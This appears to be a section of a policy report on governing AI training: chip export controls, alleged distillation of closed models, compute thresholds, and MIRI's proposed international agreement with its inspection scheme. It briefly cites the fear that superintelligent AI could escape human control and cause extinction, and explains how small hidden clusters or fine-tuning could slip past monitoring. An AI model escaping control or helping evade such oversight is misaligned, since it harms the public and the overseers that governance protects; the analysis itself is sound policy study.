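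Amodei and critics of the export controls drew opposite lessons from DeepSeek's success. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he said that three to five American companies could already build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company now could too. He thought this made the controls more important, because a capable rival can do more with each additional chip. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills that Amodei now supports to tighten the controls: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with the Chinese developers, so it would gain from tighter controls whether or not they reduced misuse.

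Good Chinese models do not show that chip controls had no effect, because nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have published with unlimited chips. A shortage can also encourage developers to find more efficient methods. If they publish those methods, chip controls could eventually make training cheaper for everyone, including people the controls never covered.

Chip controls also affect who can run a model. A chip shortage makes it harder for people in China to run private copies of large models such as Kimi K3, but it doesn't stop people in countries with plentiful chips.

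### Limits on copying

Some Chinese models are better than one would expect from their training budgets. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 within six months of GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of its estimated training computation. If better methods and data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3 a year, an eleven-fold saving would take about 2.2 years. Methods may be improving much faster than that, the estimate for GPT-5 may be too high, or the tests may overstate Kimi K2.5's ability. Moonshot may also have trained it on the outputs of closed models.

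American companies and officials say that such copying is widespread. In 2026 Anthropic alleged that Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fake accounts to collect Claude's answers as training material. The figure comes from an investigation by Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the result. The US official's allegation about Moonshot and Kimi K3 is separate.

A developer accused of distillation can offer an innocent explanation for some of the evidence. The web is full of text written by ChatGPT and Claude, so a model trained on web pages may imitate them even if its developer never deliberately collected their answers. Thousands of fake accounts would be harder to explain that way, but account records show only who asked the questions. To prove distillation, an investigator would also have to show that the answers were used in training and separate their effect from that of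 everything else the developer did.

If distillation explains much of the Chinese developers' progress, limits on chips leave an important input unrestricted: the outputs of closed models. A closed developer can restrict access to those outputs by checking its customers more carefully, without training any less. One reader of StanislavKrym's post thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have already made distillation much harder and that Chinese companies have started to fall behind as a result. Raschka's figures from December do not clearly support this, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind the closed model it matched.

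### Thresholds that forbid nothing

Most computation thresholds in current law trigger duties for developers but do not restrict training. The EU's threshold, China's proposed threshold and the one in California's SB 53 do not limit the size of a training run. The SB 53 threshold determines which developers must publish their plans for managing serious risks.

Some company leaders now want governments to have the power to stop a training run. Amodei proposes letting authorities block the training or release of a model that reaches certain capability levels without matching safety and security. He would also require a risk assessment when a company starts training a new frontier model. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how intelligent AI systems may become (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

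A limit based on capability tracks danger more closely than a limit based on FLOP, but it is harder to apply in time. A regulator, like a developer, would have to act on a forecast of a model's capabilities to keep dangerous weights from existing. If it waited for test results, the weights would already exist, and it could only stop further training and require better security.

Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. The wait is meant to keep AI systems from improving themselves faster than people can follow, so any effect on misuse would come from slower progress in general.

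Amodei calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If the negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the lead.

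### MIRI's proposed agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the kind of deal Lifland has in mind. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, mainly fear that a superintelligent AI would escape human control and cause human extinction, but they also expect a halt to reduce misuse.

Their agreement would start with the United States and China and aim to include nearly every country. It would treat training runs according to size:

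- A run above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal.
- A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and inspectors would monitor it.
- A smaller run would need neither.

The upper limit is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek's R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120b, so under the limit nobody could train either model again from scratch. The limit would also have prevented the training of Kimi K2.5.

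They chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs. They also insist that governments act before anyone trains such a model. If merely running a model could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control its use as well as further training, which would require much more intrusive measures.

### How inspectors would verify it

Inspectors cannot see a training run directly, but large runs need thousands of specialised chips, which few companies make. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that governments find existing chips, track every new one, and check what owners do with them.

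To find existing chips, governments would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, measurements of electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips could show whether a chip was training a new model or only running an existing one, so fewer inspections would be needed.

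Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored facility than that of 16 Nvidia H100s, widely used AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. For a rough comparison with the limits on training, suppose each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second. Sixteen would then reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. A group that hid ten such clusters could reach 10^24 in about ten weeks if it could connect them without losing speed, so inspectors would have to find small clusters as well as large ones.

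The agreement would also forbid research that makes general AI models more capable, because better methods would let people build stronger models within the limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would monitor them through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers, and inspectors would make sure approved training runs used only permitted methods.

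### Fine-tuning and weights already public

The agreement aims to stop new, more capable models while preserving access to current AI applications. Attackers could therefore keep using the open models they already have, and no inspector could find every private copy.

The limit on chips would restrict some of this use as a side effect. Kimi K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Each is roughly two and a half times as powerful as an H100, so eight equal about 20 H100s and would have to be in a monitored facility. A compressed version of Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B can run on eight high-end chips, so an organised group could still use it in private.

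Fine-tuning would be much harder to police than large training runs. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, restoring filtered biological knowledge took 305 million tokens on a model with 6.9 billion weights. The usual formula, 6 × weights × tokens, gives about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, which is about 800 times less than the smallest training run that would need approval. A model ten times as large would need ten times the computation and still be far below that level. The experiments used only two chips, so inspectors watching large data centres would not notice such fine-tuning even if a rule forbade it.

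A cap could still make fine-tuning less dangerous over time, because attackers would not receive better open models to start from.

### Enforcement, lost benefits and cheaper training

No binding international cap on training has ever been in force, so its effect on misuse can only be inferred from chip controls, company pauses and agreements about other technologies. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and has probably kept some states from building nuclear weapons. But India, Pakistan and Israel built them without joining, and North Korea built them after leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such precedents show an agreement is feasible, not that it would work for AI.

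A cap needs nearly every capable country to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the rule elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They propose sanctions and export controls against countries that refuse to join, and stronger action to disrupt forbidden projects if those fail. A country could join and then openly break the agreement, since it would still own its chips. Destroying the chips would greatly slow a country that did this, but Scher and colleagues wanted to keep existing AI services running.

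Supporters of the proposed agreement admit that it would give up valuable uses of future models, impose costs on industry, and end the American lead. Some of its powers, particularly the monitoring of researchers, could also help an authoritarian government. They argue that building superintelligence without an agreement could concentrate far more power in very few hands.

A cap could both help and hurt software security. Neither defenders nor attackers would get models better than today's at finding flaws, but many defenders already know of more flaws than they have time to fix. If new models stopped arriving, the open-source maintainers who fell behind on Anthropic's reports in 2026 might eventually catch up. The trade-off could be worse in medicine, because a new model might help researchers design a vaccine that nobody can make today.

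An international cap would weaken as training came to require less computation, just as a threshold in a single country does. Scher and colleagues warn that home computers could eventually train dangerous models if the trend continued, so they want to restrict research. They worry more about sudden advances than steady ones, and cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at once. A similar discovery under the agreement could make permitted runs dangerous before governments lowered the limit.

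A successful cap would also keep existing weights valuable for longer. Stolen weights now lose most of their advantage within a year or so, as open models catch up. If nobody could train better open models, a stolen copy of Mythos 5.2 or Astra could stay ahead of everything freely available for as long as the cap held. Thieves would have more reason to take those weights, and the companies holding them would have to guard them for much longer.
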